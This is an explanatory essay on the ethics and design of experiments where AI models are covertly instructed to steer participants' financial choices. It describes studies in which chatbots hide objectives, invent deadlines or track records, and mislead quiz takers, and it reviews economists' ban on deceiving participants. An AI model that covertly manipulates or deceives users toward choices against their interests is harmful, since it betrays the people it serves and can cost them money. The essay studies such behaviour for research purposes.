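# The research ethics of real financial losses in AI manipulation experiments

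## What is at issue when a study lets an AI cost people money?

In experiments on AI manipulation, people talk with an AI system instructed to steer them, and researchers measure what those people then believe or do. Some of these experiments measure financial choices, such as which product someone buys, how much of a bonus they give up, or where they invest. The most direct evidence that an AI can talk people into losing money would come from a study in which people really lose money to it. Such a study is hard to run. Experimental economists forbid lying to participants, while psychologists allow it if they reveal the truth afterwards. Both need approval from an ethics board, the committee that reviews studies on people (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB), and the board will be reluctant to leave anyone worse off.

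In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit adults online to try out an AI investment adviser. Each participant receives a $4 fee for taking part and a $10 endowment, which is money they can lose in the study, to divide between two funds. The sound fund at best returns the full amount invested, because the example leaves out growth for simplicity. The bad fund can lose all of it. Half of the participants, the control group, choose after reading a neutral fact sheet. The other half talk to the adviser before choosing. The researchers have given the adviser the goal of promoting the bad fund. This goal is covert, meaning that they don't reveal it to participants.

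The researchers have to decide whose money goes into the funds, and what to tell participants about the adviser.

### Manipulation and its harms

Few would say that an AI adviser had manipulated people if it accurately stated each fund's fees and past returns and they chose a bad fund anyway. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) call this rational persuasion, which they define as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define manipulation as exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. An adviser that invents a deadline to hurry people into the bad fund manipulates them in this sense.

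Persuasion and manipulation are easier to separate in a definition than in a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client's body. The imagined adviser would probably mix its methods in the same way, and researchers could not tell from a difference in money between the two groups which method had produced it. For this reason, the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) introduces its measure of changed beliefs and behaviour as "persuasive efficacy", though elsewhere it also uses the term manipulative efficacy.

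Philosophers also disagree about what makes influence manipulative, and this affects how a study should be designed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion. One influential version of the first account holds that manipulation is hidden influence. If that is right, researchers who disclose the adviser's goal may no longer be studying manipulation. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a teenager who nags for a new phone, since the parents know what the teenager wants. An adviser could likewise manipulate openly by nagging. But exaggerating the merits of one option probably works best on someone who thinks the advice is objective, which gives researchers a reason to hide the adviser's goal.

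El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome, and the imagined study can produce either without the other. If the adviser invents its deadline, and a participant ignores the deadline and picks the sound fund, she has suffered no outcome harm. Akbulut and colleagues would still count a process harm, because the adviser tried to subvert her reasoning. If an honest adviser recommends a fund on good evidence and the fund collapses, the participant is poorer but has not been manipulated. Not everyone accepts that manipulation always harms. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, as cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that it is not even typically bad, since so much of it merely eases social life. The more common position is that manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target, and that any harm it does adds to the wrong.

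Money measures only the outcome of manipulation, but some regulation depends on that outcome. Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A study that recorded the adviser's techniques but no losses would leave open whether they met that condition.

A second ambiguity concerns the word deception. In research ethics it means giving participants false information about the study. El-Sayed and colleagues use it for a form of manipulation that instils false beliefs. When the adviser makes up a track record for the bad fund, it deceives in their sense. Whether the researchers have also deceived anyone depends on how they introduced the adviser. If they called it impartial, they gave false information about the study. If they said only that participants would discuss two funds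 with an AI, they withheld the covert goal, and whether withholding counts as deception is disputed. Charness, Samek and van de Ven (2021), in *What is considered deception in experimental economics?*, quote the economist John Hey, who sees "a world of difference" between not telling people things and telling them wrong things. But according to Samek's summary in the USC Schaeffer Center's *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, the experimental economists they surveyed put strategically omitting relevant information among the most deceptive of a set of common practices, and withholding the adviser's goal looks very much like that kind of omission.

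Either way, the researchers would normally owe participants a debriefing: an account, after the study, of what was hidden or false, and why.

### Did the study cause a loss?

Suppose the adviser is effective. Manipulated participants keep $4 of their $10 on average, and the control group keeps $9. With the fee, the average manipulated participant leaves with $8 and the average control participant with $13.

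| Baseline | Manipulated participant | Control participant |
|---|---|---|
| Money on arrival | $8 richer | $13 richer |
| The $14 handed over | $6 short | $1 short |
| The control group's $13 | $5 behind | – |

The loss the study caused can therefore be put at zero, $6 or $5. A real loss leaves a participant with less money than she had before the study, and nobody here lost money in that sense. The manipulated participant missed out on a gain, earning $6 less than she could have. The control group fell $1 short without any adviser, so $6 overstates the adviser's effect. The remaining $5 is the effect of the manipulation, which the researchers ran the study to measure.

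Theories of harm do not settle which baseline to use. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, distinguishes comparative accounts, which define harm as being worse off, from non-comparative ones, which define it as being badly off. The comparison can be with how things were before or with how they would otherwise have been. Philosophers seldom take the comparison with the past seriously, but Unruh defends it as the more plausible of the two. In the imagined study, each comparison can be made in two ways. "Before" may mean before the participant arrived or just after she received the $10. "Otherwise" may mean if she had been in the control group, in which case she is $5 behind, or if she had not taken part, in which case she is $8 ahead. On a non-comparative account, a shortfall this small would hardly count as harm unless the participant was already very poor.

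The answers change if participants invest $10 of their own money. The adviser is just as effective, so the manipulated participant gets $4 back, collects her $4 fee and goes home with a real loss of $2. The control participant goes home $3 richer, and the gap between them is still $5. The $2 figure slightly understates the manipulated participant's loss, because the fee was supposed to pay for her time.

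Whose money is at risk makes no difference to the experiment's arithmetic, but it may affect how participants behave. Rosenboim and Shavit (2012), in *Whose money is it anyway?*, argue that people who receive their reward at the time of the experiment may decide as if the money were not their own. If so, participants may give up an endowment more easily than their savings, and the $5 gap would be a poor guide to how much of their own money people could lose to the same adviser.

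Averages also do not show how losses were distributed. Manipulated participants keep $4 on average if each of them keeps $4, but also if six in ten lose everything and four in ten keep the full $10. The researchers also cannot tell which of those who lost money would have picked the bad fund without any advice. They can show that the adviser cost the group money, but usually not that it cost a given participant anything, which makes it difficult to decide whom to compensate.

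### Three aims

Researchers planning such a study have reason to want stakes that are real, instructions that are true, and nobody left worse off.

The stakes are the difference in money between the best and worst outcomes a participant can bring about, $10 in the example. They matter because agreeing with a friendly adviser costs nothing when the money is imaginary. Economists ask for payment rules that are incentive-compatible, meaning that participants do best by choosing what they really prefer. A rule can be incentive-compatible with only a few cents at stake and no possibility of a real loss. Akbulut and colleagues describe their own study as incentive-compatible and free of real-world harm, and say that inducing real harm in an experiment on people would be indefensible. Large stakes are harder to arrange than incentive-compatible rules. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), which examines incentives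 in studies of people making decisions with AI help, notes that it is difficult to reproduce the stakes of real decisions with participants from crowdsourcing platforms, who take part mainly for the pay.

Telling participants the truth and protecting their welfare are separate aims. In *Experimental methods* (2026), the economist Uri Gneezy describes a case in which researchers promise participants $10 if a coin lands heads, then tell everyone it landed heads without tossing it. Each participant gains $10, even though the researchers lied to them.

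In many experiments, the three aims are largely compatible. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would keep and how much they would give to a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with an AI first. The researchers told everyone that the study involved no deception and that they would carry out a winner's decision with real money. They could be this open because the choice had no bad option for an AI to promote.

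Manipulation research strains all three aims at once. The adviser succeeds when people end up with less money than they would otherwise have had, so the $5 loss that researchers want to measure is one that the third aim, taken strictly, requires them to prevent. The adviser's covert goal is in tension with the second aim, and without the first the result means little. The aims also conflict over repayment, which is money paid after a study so that no participant is worse off for having been manipulated. If researchers announce a planned repayment beforehand, bad choices no longer cost participants anything, which removes the stakes. If they tell participants that their choices alone decide what they take home, they say something false. If they don't mention repayment, they face the dispute over withholding information again.

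Giving up one aim makes the other two easier to meet. With hypothetical money, researchers can truthfully say that nothing is at stake, and nobody's pay suffers, though they still do not disclose the covert goal. They could instead lie by telling participants that the $10 depends on their choice, then pay everyone $14.

Researchers can instead keep the instructions true and let people earn less. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct quiz answers and warned them that a chat partner, human or AI, "may or may not be helpful". People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, but accuracy fell to 55.1% when the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the wrong answer. Whether Liu and colleagues gave up the third aim again depends on the baseline, because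 the quiz takers missed out on a gain but didn't lose money they already had.

This is one way of organising the problem, and nobody has proved that the three aims exclude one another. Each can be met to a degree, and they sometimes support one another. Gneezy reports an old worry among economists that participants who distrust the instructions will not respond to the payments either. If so, a lie told to protect participants could also leave the study without effective stakes.

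A study can also partly protect participants from losses. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a chatbot covertly promote certain e-books to people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception. Participants chose between their book and $1, heard the truth in a debriefing, and chose again. The second choice set their bonus, so they could swap the book for a dollar but not for the book they might have picked without the chatbot. In another condition, the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products and labelled those products as sponsored. Of these participants, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who had no warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. Telling people the truth may therefore reduce the chatbot's effect only slightly,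 at least where a poor choice costs no more than an e-book.

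## What have participants in AI manipulation studies stood to lose?

A choice between an e-book and a dollar is a fairly typical financial decision in this research. In some experiments participants were offered a few dollars or pounds more, and in others the money was imaginary. None of the experiments described below could have left participants with less money than they had before the study. At most, they could forgo money they might have earned in it. In the largest experiment, even that loss was partly fictional, because the researchers had invented the investments, charities and products that participants thought they were paying for.

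### An investment that never took place

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering finance, public policy and health in each of the US, the UK and India. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as promoting one of two funds, and randomly assigned participants to three groups of roughly equal size. One group talked to a version told to use specific manipulative techniques. Another talked to a version that also had a covert goal but was told not to deceive people or invent information. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so a neutral fact sheet might have given a different baseline.

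In the finance task, participants heard that they were testing an AI investment platform. They divided an imaginary $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, talked to the AI or read the cards, and then divided the money again. They learned only after locking in their final split that they had an extra dollar in an "investment wallet", on top of a guaranteed bonus of $1. They could keep the extra dollar or invest any of it in their chosen strategy, which the researchers said they would run through past market data. Invested money would double if the strategy gained more than 5%, halve if it lost more than 5%, and otherwise stay the same.

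Participants who kept the dollar were due $2 in all, while those who invested it were due $3, $2 or $1.50. The best and worst outcomes were $1.50 apart, but the worst was only 50 cents less than the payment for keeping the dollar.

The researchers never invested anything or ran the market test. They disclosed this in a debriefing that included a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. Their paper lists the promised pay-outs but not the final payments. Those payments cannot have followed the rule participants had read, because there was no market test to decide whose dollar had doubled. If the researchers paid everyone the same amount, nobody lost money by following the AI's advice.

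The figures for India are inconsistent. The main text gives the extra bonus as ₹180, while the instructions for Indian participants give it as ₹60, with a maximum total of ₹180. The instructions are probably right, and the main text may give the maximum total by mistake. Indian participants also read that they could lose "part or all" of their investment, although the accompanying pay-out table showed a loss of only half.

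In the policy task, participants had a guaranteed bonus of $3 (£3 in the UK, ₹180 in India). They could give any part of it, in steps of 10%, to a non-profit that campaigned for the view they had just expressed. In the health task, they could give up between a fifth and all of their bonus for a short trial of a food supplement, and a larger payment bought a longer trial. The non-profits and supplements did not exist. The researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window during the study to stop them from looking up the non-profits.

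The counts that Akbulut and colleagues publish give these shares of participants who committed money:

| Task | AI told to manipulate | AI told not to deceive | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: invested | 62.3% | 59.9% | 52.1% |
| Policy: donated | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11.0% | 9.9% | 9.7% |

Only the finance differences between AI and cards were statistically significant. The odds of investing were 1.52 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 1.81), and 1.38 times as high with the AI told not to deceive. In the policy task, the odds of donating were 1.25 times as high with the manipulative AI as with the cards, but the interval ran from 0.99 to 1.58, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to a fairly large one. In the health task, there was little sign of any effect on money.

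The two versions of the AI did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks, so it is hard to say what manipulation added. The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations, where they found at least one in 30.3% of the manipulative AI's replies and 8.8% of the other's. They did not measure how much of the AI's influence was manipulative in finance, the only subject where it clearly affected what participants did with their money.

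Akbulut and colleagues also found differences between the three countries on every monetary measure. Those tests pooled the AI groups with the control group, so they show that people in some countries were more willing to part with their bonus, whether or not an AI had talked to them. The bonuses also differed in value. £3 is worth more than $3, and ₹180 is worth less at market exchange rates, though it buys more in India than the exchange rate suggests.

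### Was investing the dollar a mistake?

To show that an AI persuaded people to lose money, a study needs an option that is worse for them, and the finance task did not clearly have one. An invested dollar could double, halve or stay the same, so investing was better on average as long as doubling was more than half as likely as halving. If all three outcomes were equally likely, an invested dollar would become about $1.17 on average. It would be odd to describe people who invested as victims, although a cautious participant might have preferred to keep the dollar.

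Some participants could invest their dollar at almost no risk. The description of the stable fund in the US and UK mentioned a gain of around 8% in a good year and a loss of around 2% in a bad one, and the dollar would halve only if the loss reached 5%. If the market test covered a year like those described, someone who had put everything into that fund could therefore expect either to double her dollar or to get it back. By keeping the dollar, she would have given up the chance to double it. If she had put more than about 13% of her money in the risky fund, whose description mentioned losses of 25% or more, a bad year for both funds would have halved the dollar.

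Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harmful outcomes. But they also say that manipulation causes outcome harm only if the change is against the person's interests. Investing a dollar or moving money from one reasonable fund to another isn't obviously against a person's interests. They suggest that the AI may have been so effective in finance because conversation let people engage more deeply with the technical details. If so, some participants may have invested because they understood their strategy better.

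Even on the worst assumptions, the sums are tiny. If everyone who invested had put in the whole dollar and every investment had halved, the manipulative AI's group would have lost about five cents more per person than the cards group.

Donations are no easier to classify as losses. The non-profit always shared the participant's final view, so a person who gave it $1 was supporting a view she had just expressed. If the AI had manipulated her into that view, the donation might count as harm. But the study also allowed for people who already agreed with the AI, and their donations might only show that they cared about the issue. Either way, the donation was clearly a bad deal because the non-profit didn't exist, and the researchers were responsible for that.

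The claim that the study was incentive-compatible holds only in the sense that participants had reason to act on their preferences if they believed what they had read. The rule they read rewarded them for choosing what they really preferred. A person who would rather have the gamble than a certain dollar should invest, and one who would rather have the dollar should keep it. But the researchers applied a different rule, because the market outcomes that were supposed to set the payment did not exist.

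Telling participants that their dollar will be invested may be enough to make them choose carefully, because people respond to the payoffs they expect. But the result then depends on whether they believed what they were told. The quiz before the investment decision tested whether they understood the payouts, not whether they believed in them. Someone who suspected that the study would not really invest her dollar could have answered every question correctly and then clicked whichever button she liked.

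The order of the tasks weakens the claim further. The AI had its largest effects on how participants split the imaginary $1,000, a decision they made before they knew that any real money would depend on it. Among people who started out favouring the other fund, 65.1% of those who talked to the manipulative AI switched to the fund it promoted, compared with 35.2% of those who read cards. That gap of 30 percentage points is about three times the gap in willingness to invest the dollar. The difference does not establish that real money makes people three times as resistant, because one question was which fund to choose and the other was whether to bet on the choice.

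One measure involved participants' real finances. The researchers offered them a consultation with a professional financial adviser about applying their strategy to their own money. Of those who had talked to the manipulative AI, 19.7% accepted, compared with 17.0% of those who had read the cards, a difference that was not significant. Even a clear difference would have been ambiguous, because asking a professional before investing is usually sensible.

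Akbulut and colleagues list the absence of real-world harm among their study's limitations. They regard inducing such harm as "not defensible", so they aimed for "low-level ostensible harm", partly on the grounds that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

Ethical limits also restricted what the AI could do. The researchers ran simulated conversations in which another AI model played the participant, and noted that they could make the manipulator more adversarial there than was acceptable with people. In these simulations, 64.5% of the manipulative AI's replies contained a manipulative technique, about twice the share in the real policy conversations. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to how simulated participants behave, but the AI that people talked to may also have been milder than one a fraudster would use.

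### Prizes for correct answers

The quiz experiment described earlier, which Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) also published under the title *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, avoids several of these problems. The prizes were real, and the questions had correct answers, so it was clear when the AI had persuaded someone to choose badly. The researchers gave participants some warning about their chat partner but hid whether the partner was trying to help or mislead them on any given question. They instructed Claude to pretend throughout that it was steering people towards the right answer.

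Every participant received £5 for about half an hour. The most accurate quiz takers also won £10 each, with 50 prizes for those who had a chat partner and 25 for those who took the quiz alone. The most anyone could lose through bad advice was a £10 prize, which is more than the bonuses in the Google DeepMind study. But about 700 quiz takers had a partner, human or AI, so only roughly 7% of them won a prize.

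The paper's abstract describes the AI's misleading advice as "leading to lower earnings". However, Schoenegger and colleagues report participants' accuracy, not their earnings, and the prize rule makes it hard to infer one from the other. Because the number of prizes was fixed, misleading advice could change who won, but the group with partners would have shared £500 however many questions its members got wrong.

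The rule also created a gap in earnings that had nothing to do with persuasion. There were 25 prizes for the 180 quiz takers without a partner, which gave them about a 14% chance of winning, twice that of people with a partner. Their average bonus was about £1.40, compared with 70p for people with a partner, but this difference is not evidence that partners lowered people's earnings.

There is another reason to doubt that the AI reduced earnings much. Each quiz taker got both honest and misleading advice, because the researchers randomly chose which kind the partner would give on each question. Claude's misleading advice reduced accuracy to 55.1%, but its honest advice raised it to 82.4%. The midpoint is just under 69%, close to the 70.2% scored by people who worked alone, so Claude's help nearly offset its deception over a whole quiz.

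Individuals may still have lost out. A quiz taker who was randomly assigned more misleading advice than her competitors was less likely to win £10. The researchers can't say who would have won without the misleading advice, for much the same reason that they couldn't identify the victims of the imaginary investment adviser. They debriefed participants, telling them who or what their partner had been and giving the correct answers to questions whose answers were already known, but they don't report repaying anyone.

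A follow-up with 559 people and a different AI model, DeepSeek v3, used the same payment scheme and added questions about personal finance, such as whether gold had outperformed American shares over the past century. The researchers chose these because mistaken beliefs about money can cost people money outside the study. Across all questions, accuracy was 75.3% among people working alone and 57.8% when DeepSeek argued for the wrong answer.

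The experiment also suggests that people become warier after they catch an AI misleading them. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude was arguing against, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Quiz takers with human partners showed no such drop. An experiment with a single decision, such as investing the dollar, gives participants no chance to become warier, so it might overstate how much the same AI could take from them over a longer period, although a real fraudster may need only one decision.

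### Losses on paper

Using imaginary money avoids most of the complications about payment. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) took this approach with 233 participants in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. Some participants considered hypothetical purchases, and others considered emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. The researchers gave each scenario four options, designing one to be best and three to be harmful. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options were a product that did not exist, one that was excessive, and one that would make the buyer dependent on it. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI.

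The AI was neutral, had a hidden objective, or had both a hidden objective and a set of psychological tactics. When the conversation was about a purchase, roughly 60% of people who talked to either manipulative version moved to a harmful option. The figure for the neutral version is 28.3% in the paper's results section but 35.8% in its abstract. The figure for the AI with only a hidden objective also differs slightly, at 61.4% in the results section and 62.3% in the abstract. The effect of that AI was therefore either 33 or 26 percentage points, which is large either way. Adding tactics made no detectable difference to how often people moved to a harmful option.

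Unlike the investment task, this study included options that would plainly have been bad for a real buyer. But nobody had to buy anything, and a person who knows that may accept a recommendation she would check if her own money were involved. Akbulut and colleagues found a gap of about ten points when people thought a dollar was at stake, but comparing the two studies cannot show how much the lack of real stakes matters, because they used different tasks, AI systems and control groups. Sabour and colleagues compared their manipulative AI with a helpful one, which should produce a larger gap than a comparison with one-sided cards.

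Sabour and colleagues used imaginary stakes to protect participants. They also screened out people whose physical or mental health might make them vulnerable to distress, and told everyone afterwards what the study was about and which options were best. Screening is sensible, but it excludes some of the people whom manipulation might hurt most. Unemployed participants seemed to make more harmful financial choices than those in full-time work, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.08). If the pattern is real, people who can least afford to lose money would be among the easiest to manipulate into harmful financial choices.

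The secrecy was only partly successful. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of participants who had talked to the version with tactics mentioned signs of ulterior motives without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who had talked to the version with only a hidden objective. Most people still rated both versions as helpful.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) was further removed from money, since it measured only beliefs. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK discussed an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In some groups, the model had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful, such as the commercial interests of the system's owner, or could serve the user's wellbeing. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question,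 the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

Participants could not lose money by moving a slider, but someone who left the study with more faith in risky investments could later lose savings, and the researchers would never hear about it. A full debriefing is meant to prevent such losses. Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided extreme and high-stakes harms, and acknowledge that their data may understate manipulation where more is at stake. They suggest that later studies also measure behaviour, such as how much people are willing to pay.

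Two studies suggest that an AI's effect is hard to judge from its words alone, which makes it hard to study manipulation without having anyone act on it. Shen and colleagues tested four existing methods for scoring manipulative or persuasive language, which together gave nine measures. Only one measure was significantly correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.137). In Akbulut and colleagues' policy conversations, some manipulative techniques were associated with more change in people's views and others, including appeals to fear and guilt, with less.

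AI models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict a participant's final rating from her initial rating and the conversation. The changes they predicted correlated with the real changes at about 0.4, but their predictions were off by an average of 14 to 17 points on the 100-point scale. That is too imprecise to replace a measurement, particularly as the typical participant's belief barely moved. Even an accurate prediction of a participant's belief would not establish what she would do with her money.

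### The stakes side by side

In the table, a loss is the shortfall from the safe choice or the best available prize. The table includes the e-book study by Salvi and colleagues for comparison.

| Study | Most a participant could lose, as described to her | What the researchers paid | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, finance | 50 cents of an extra $1 | Not reported; no investment took place | Whether people invested |
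| Akbulut and colleagues, policy | $3 bonus | Not reported; the non-profits were invented | Whether people donated |
| Akbulut and colleagues, health | Whole bonus | Not reported; the supplements were invented | Whether people paid for a trial |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | £10 prize | £5 each, plus £10 for the most accurate | Correct answers and agreement with the partner |
| Salvi and colleagues | $1, or a book she would have liked more | Whichever she chose after the debriefing | Choice of a promoted book |
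| Sabour and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing that depended on the choice | Moves to a harmful option |
| Shen and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing that depended on the rating | Change in belief |

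## Why do experimental economists forbid deception?

In the Google DeepMind finance task, many economists would object more to the market test that never took place than to the 50 cents at risk. Most economics journals reject experiments that give participants false information, even if the lie does them no harm. Some economists think such lies are wrong in themselves, but the usual defence of the ban is practical. It applies most strongly where money is involved, because a payment influences people's choices only if they expect to receive it.

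### How the ban arose

Economists usually trace the ban to Sidney Siegel, a psychologist and statistician active in the 1950s and early 1960s. Charness and colleagues report that Vernon Smith, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on experimental markets, credited Siegel with the precepts that researchers have to pay participants and that participants have to believe what researchers tell them. In a 1964 passage that Gneezy quotes, Siegel warned that college students knew so much about experimental hoaxes that they might not believe a researcher who promised to pay them.

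Smith argued against deception in print from 1976, and he and the economist Charles Plott did most to establish the norm. Smith later wrote, "My real reason was that it is immoral", but he also asked how participants could believe any of the instructions if experimenters used deception. The economist David Cooper asked Plott and others about the history and learned that the norm had grown gradually out of the two men's early papers. They worried about losing control of their experiments, and they wanted to set themselves apart from psychologists and convince economic theorists that their tests were clean. Gneezy suggests that economists have less need to prove themselves now.

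The written rule against deception has become stricter. *Experimental Economics' Inconsistent Ban on Deception* (Hersch, 2015) reports that when the journal *Experimental Economics* began in 1998, its editors asked only that authors carefully explain any deception. The journal now won't consider papers that use it. Individual reviewers vary more in how they treat deception. Hersch cites a survey by the economist Michał Krawczyk in which 60% of respondents had reviewed an economics paper they considered deceptive. Of these, a third said they would always recommend rejection, about half would treat the deception as a major weakness, and 15% would give it little weight.

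Economists also tolerate some outright lies. In audit studies, which test for discrimination, researchers pose as job applicants or car buyers and waste the time of real employers and salespeople. Gneezy asks why this is acceptable when lying to paid volunteers is not. The moral argument against deception doesn't obviously explain the difference, but the practical one might, because a car dealer who discovers the lie is unlikely to be a subject in later laboratory experiments anyway.

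### Why payment depends on belief

Smith's method, induced-value theory, uses payments to control what each action is worth to a participant. A researcher can make a worthless token worth $5 to a participant by promising to buy it for $5. If the participant doubts the promise, the researcher no longer knows what the token is worth to her.

The same problem would affect the imaginary investment adviser experiment, in which participants have $10 to lose. Suppose one participant thinks there is only a 50% chance that the researchers will apply the payment rule, and otherwise expects the same payment whatever she does. For her, the expected difference between the best and worst outcomes is $5. More generally, if she thinks the rule is real with probability *p*, her expected stakes are *p* × $10. At *p* = 0 the money is hypothetical to her, even if the researchers later apply the rule.

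The researchers observe her choice but not *p*, so they can't tell whether she was persuaded or indifferent. Disbelief can instead make the AI seem less persuasive than it would be with an unsuspecting customer, because someone who suspects a trick may distrust the adviser too.

### The public-good argument

So far this is a reason for researchers to be believed, which a skilled liar might manage. The argument for a ban concerns what happens after participants learn the truth. Economists treat participants' trust as a public good, which every researcher uses and any researcher can damage. Hersch sets out the reasoning, which he calls the "argument from public bads", roughly as follows:

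1. A researcher lies to participants, and they find out.
2. Some of them join another researcher's study and, remembering the lie, only partly believe the instructions.
3. The second researcher doesn't know how much they believe, and so doesn't know what they expect from each option.
4. People's choices depend on both their preferences and their expectations. A researcher who doesn't know the expectations cannot work out the preferences from the choices.

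Hersch illustrates this with a 1994 experiment without deception, in which Robert Forsythe and colleagues asked people to divide $10 with a stranger in another room. When the stranger could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, 75% of senders offered at least half. When the stranger had to accept, only 21% did. Forsythe and colleagues concluded that a concern for fairness could not by itself explain the generous offers. But if senders had suspected that the other room was empty, they would have had no one to be fair to, and their low offers would have been poor evidence about fairness. They would have had some reason to suspect this, because inventing the strangers would have saved the researchers money.

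A researcher who deceives participants gets a publishable result, while much of the harm falls on other researchers. *The Costs of Deception* (Ortmann and Hertwig, 2002) describes this as a moral hazard, because researchers who may decide for themselves whether deception is worthwhile will weigh their private benefit against a harm that everyone shares. This is why economists prefer a ban enforced by journals to letting each researcher decide. Tim Cason, a former editor of *Experimental Economics*, used to half-joke that he might publish a deceptive paper but would then reject every later paper from the same laboratory.

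Economists' ban on deception protects participants' trust only if they don't learn distrust from studies in other disciplines. In 1979 Plott and David Grether assumed that students could tell an economics experiment from a psychology experiment. That assumption is less safe for people who take part in studies from many disciplines on the same website. *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior* (Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser, 2022) found that only 11% of 1,209 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform said they had never been deceived in a study. Economists who recruit there may be protecting a reputation for honesty that participants can't know about.

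### Lies and omissions

Experimental economists generally forbid false statements but allow many omissions. Gneezy, who defines deception more broadly than most of his colleagues, gives the example of a 58-year-old man who tells a stranger that his age is closer to 50 than to 40. He hasn't lied, but the stranger may well conclude that he is in his late forties. The economists' rule would usually allow the statement.

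Researchers have good reason to distinguish withholding information from lying, because they can't tell participants everything they know, and announcing a hypothesis could change the behaviour they want to study. But omissions can mislead as effectively as lies. Ortmann and Hertwig point out that participants fill gaps with default assumptions, such as that the others taking part in the experiment are the people in the room with them. They suggest that breaking such an assumption can create suspicion even if the researcher said nothing false.

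Hersch turns this into an objection to the ban. He describes several practices that economists publish without much trouble:

- Simon Gächter and Christian Thöni sorted people into groups according to how cooperative they had been in an earlier task. They didn't mention beforehand that the earlier task would matter, because participants could have profited by pretending to be generous.
- Antonio Merlo and Andrew Schotter let participants finish 75 rounds of a task and then announced one more. The surprise was useful only because everyone had assumed that 75 was the total.
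- Sheryl Ball and colleagues gave some participants a gold star and a round of applause on the basis of an economics quiz. They awarded the stars by adding up the numbers that people had written as answers, right or wrong, and relied on everyone to assume that the winners had done well.

None of these researchers lied, but a participant who learns about the gold stars has much the same reason to doubt the next study as one who was lied to. Hersch concludes that if the public-good argument justifies banning lies, it also justifies banning these practices.

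Defenders of the present rule can reply that a line must be drawn somewhere, and that drawing it between lying and omitting prevents the most damage while allowing useful research. Hersch doubts that this line also separates too much deception from a tolerable amount, and he is right that the public-good argument alone doesn't show that it does. A better defence may be that the rule is easy to apply, because a reviewer can check the instructions for false statements but can't check everything a researcher left out. That would justify treating lies more strictly than omissions, but it wouldn't make a misleading omission harmless.

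### Does one lie spoil the next study?

In *To deceive or not to deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) tested the argument's second step, an empirical claim, by deceiving some of their participants. They recruited 261 people, most of them students, from a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. In each pair, one player could send any part of $20 to the other. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Half of the sessions paired people with each other. In the other half, 129 people unknowingly played against a computer that imitated human play, and they learned this while waiting for their cheques.

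Two to three weeks later, a different researcher invited everyone to what looked like an unrelated study and offered an extra $10 for coming. The 142 people who returned divided $20 with a stranger, chose between lotteries and played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Outcome | Deceived | Not deceived |
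|---|---|---|
| Returned | 51% | 58% |
| Women who returned | 43% | 66% |
| Men who returned | 65% | 48% |
| Kept when dividing $20 | $14.92 | $14.58 |
| Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | 68% | 65% |
| Made inconsistent lottery choices | 13.8% | 2.6% |

Overall, people who had been deceived were not significantly less likely to return, although Gneezy writes that they were. The estimate was also imprecise, with standard errors that imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 19 percentage points to a rise of about 5. The fall among women was significant even after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The evidence for a rise among men was weaker, and no one seems to have predicted it.

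The lottery result matters most for studies of financial decisions. Participants made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, and the riskier one became more attractive with each choice. Someone who is paying attention should switch from safe to risky once. Nine of the 65 deceived participants switched back and forth, compared with two of the 77 who were not deceived. Jamison and colleagues suspect that the deceived group took the games less seriously, as Siegel would have feared. But the numbers are small, and after the correction the difference was significant only among women, and only at the 10% level. Nearly half of the original participants did not return, so the difference may also reflect who came back.

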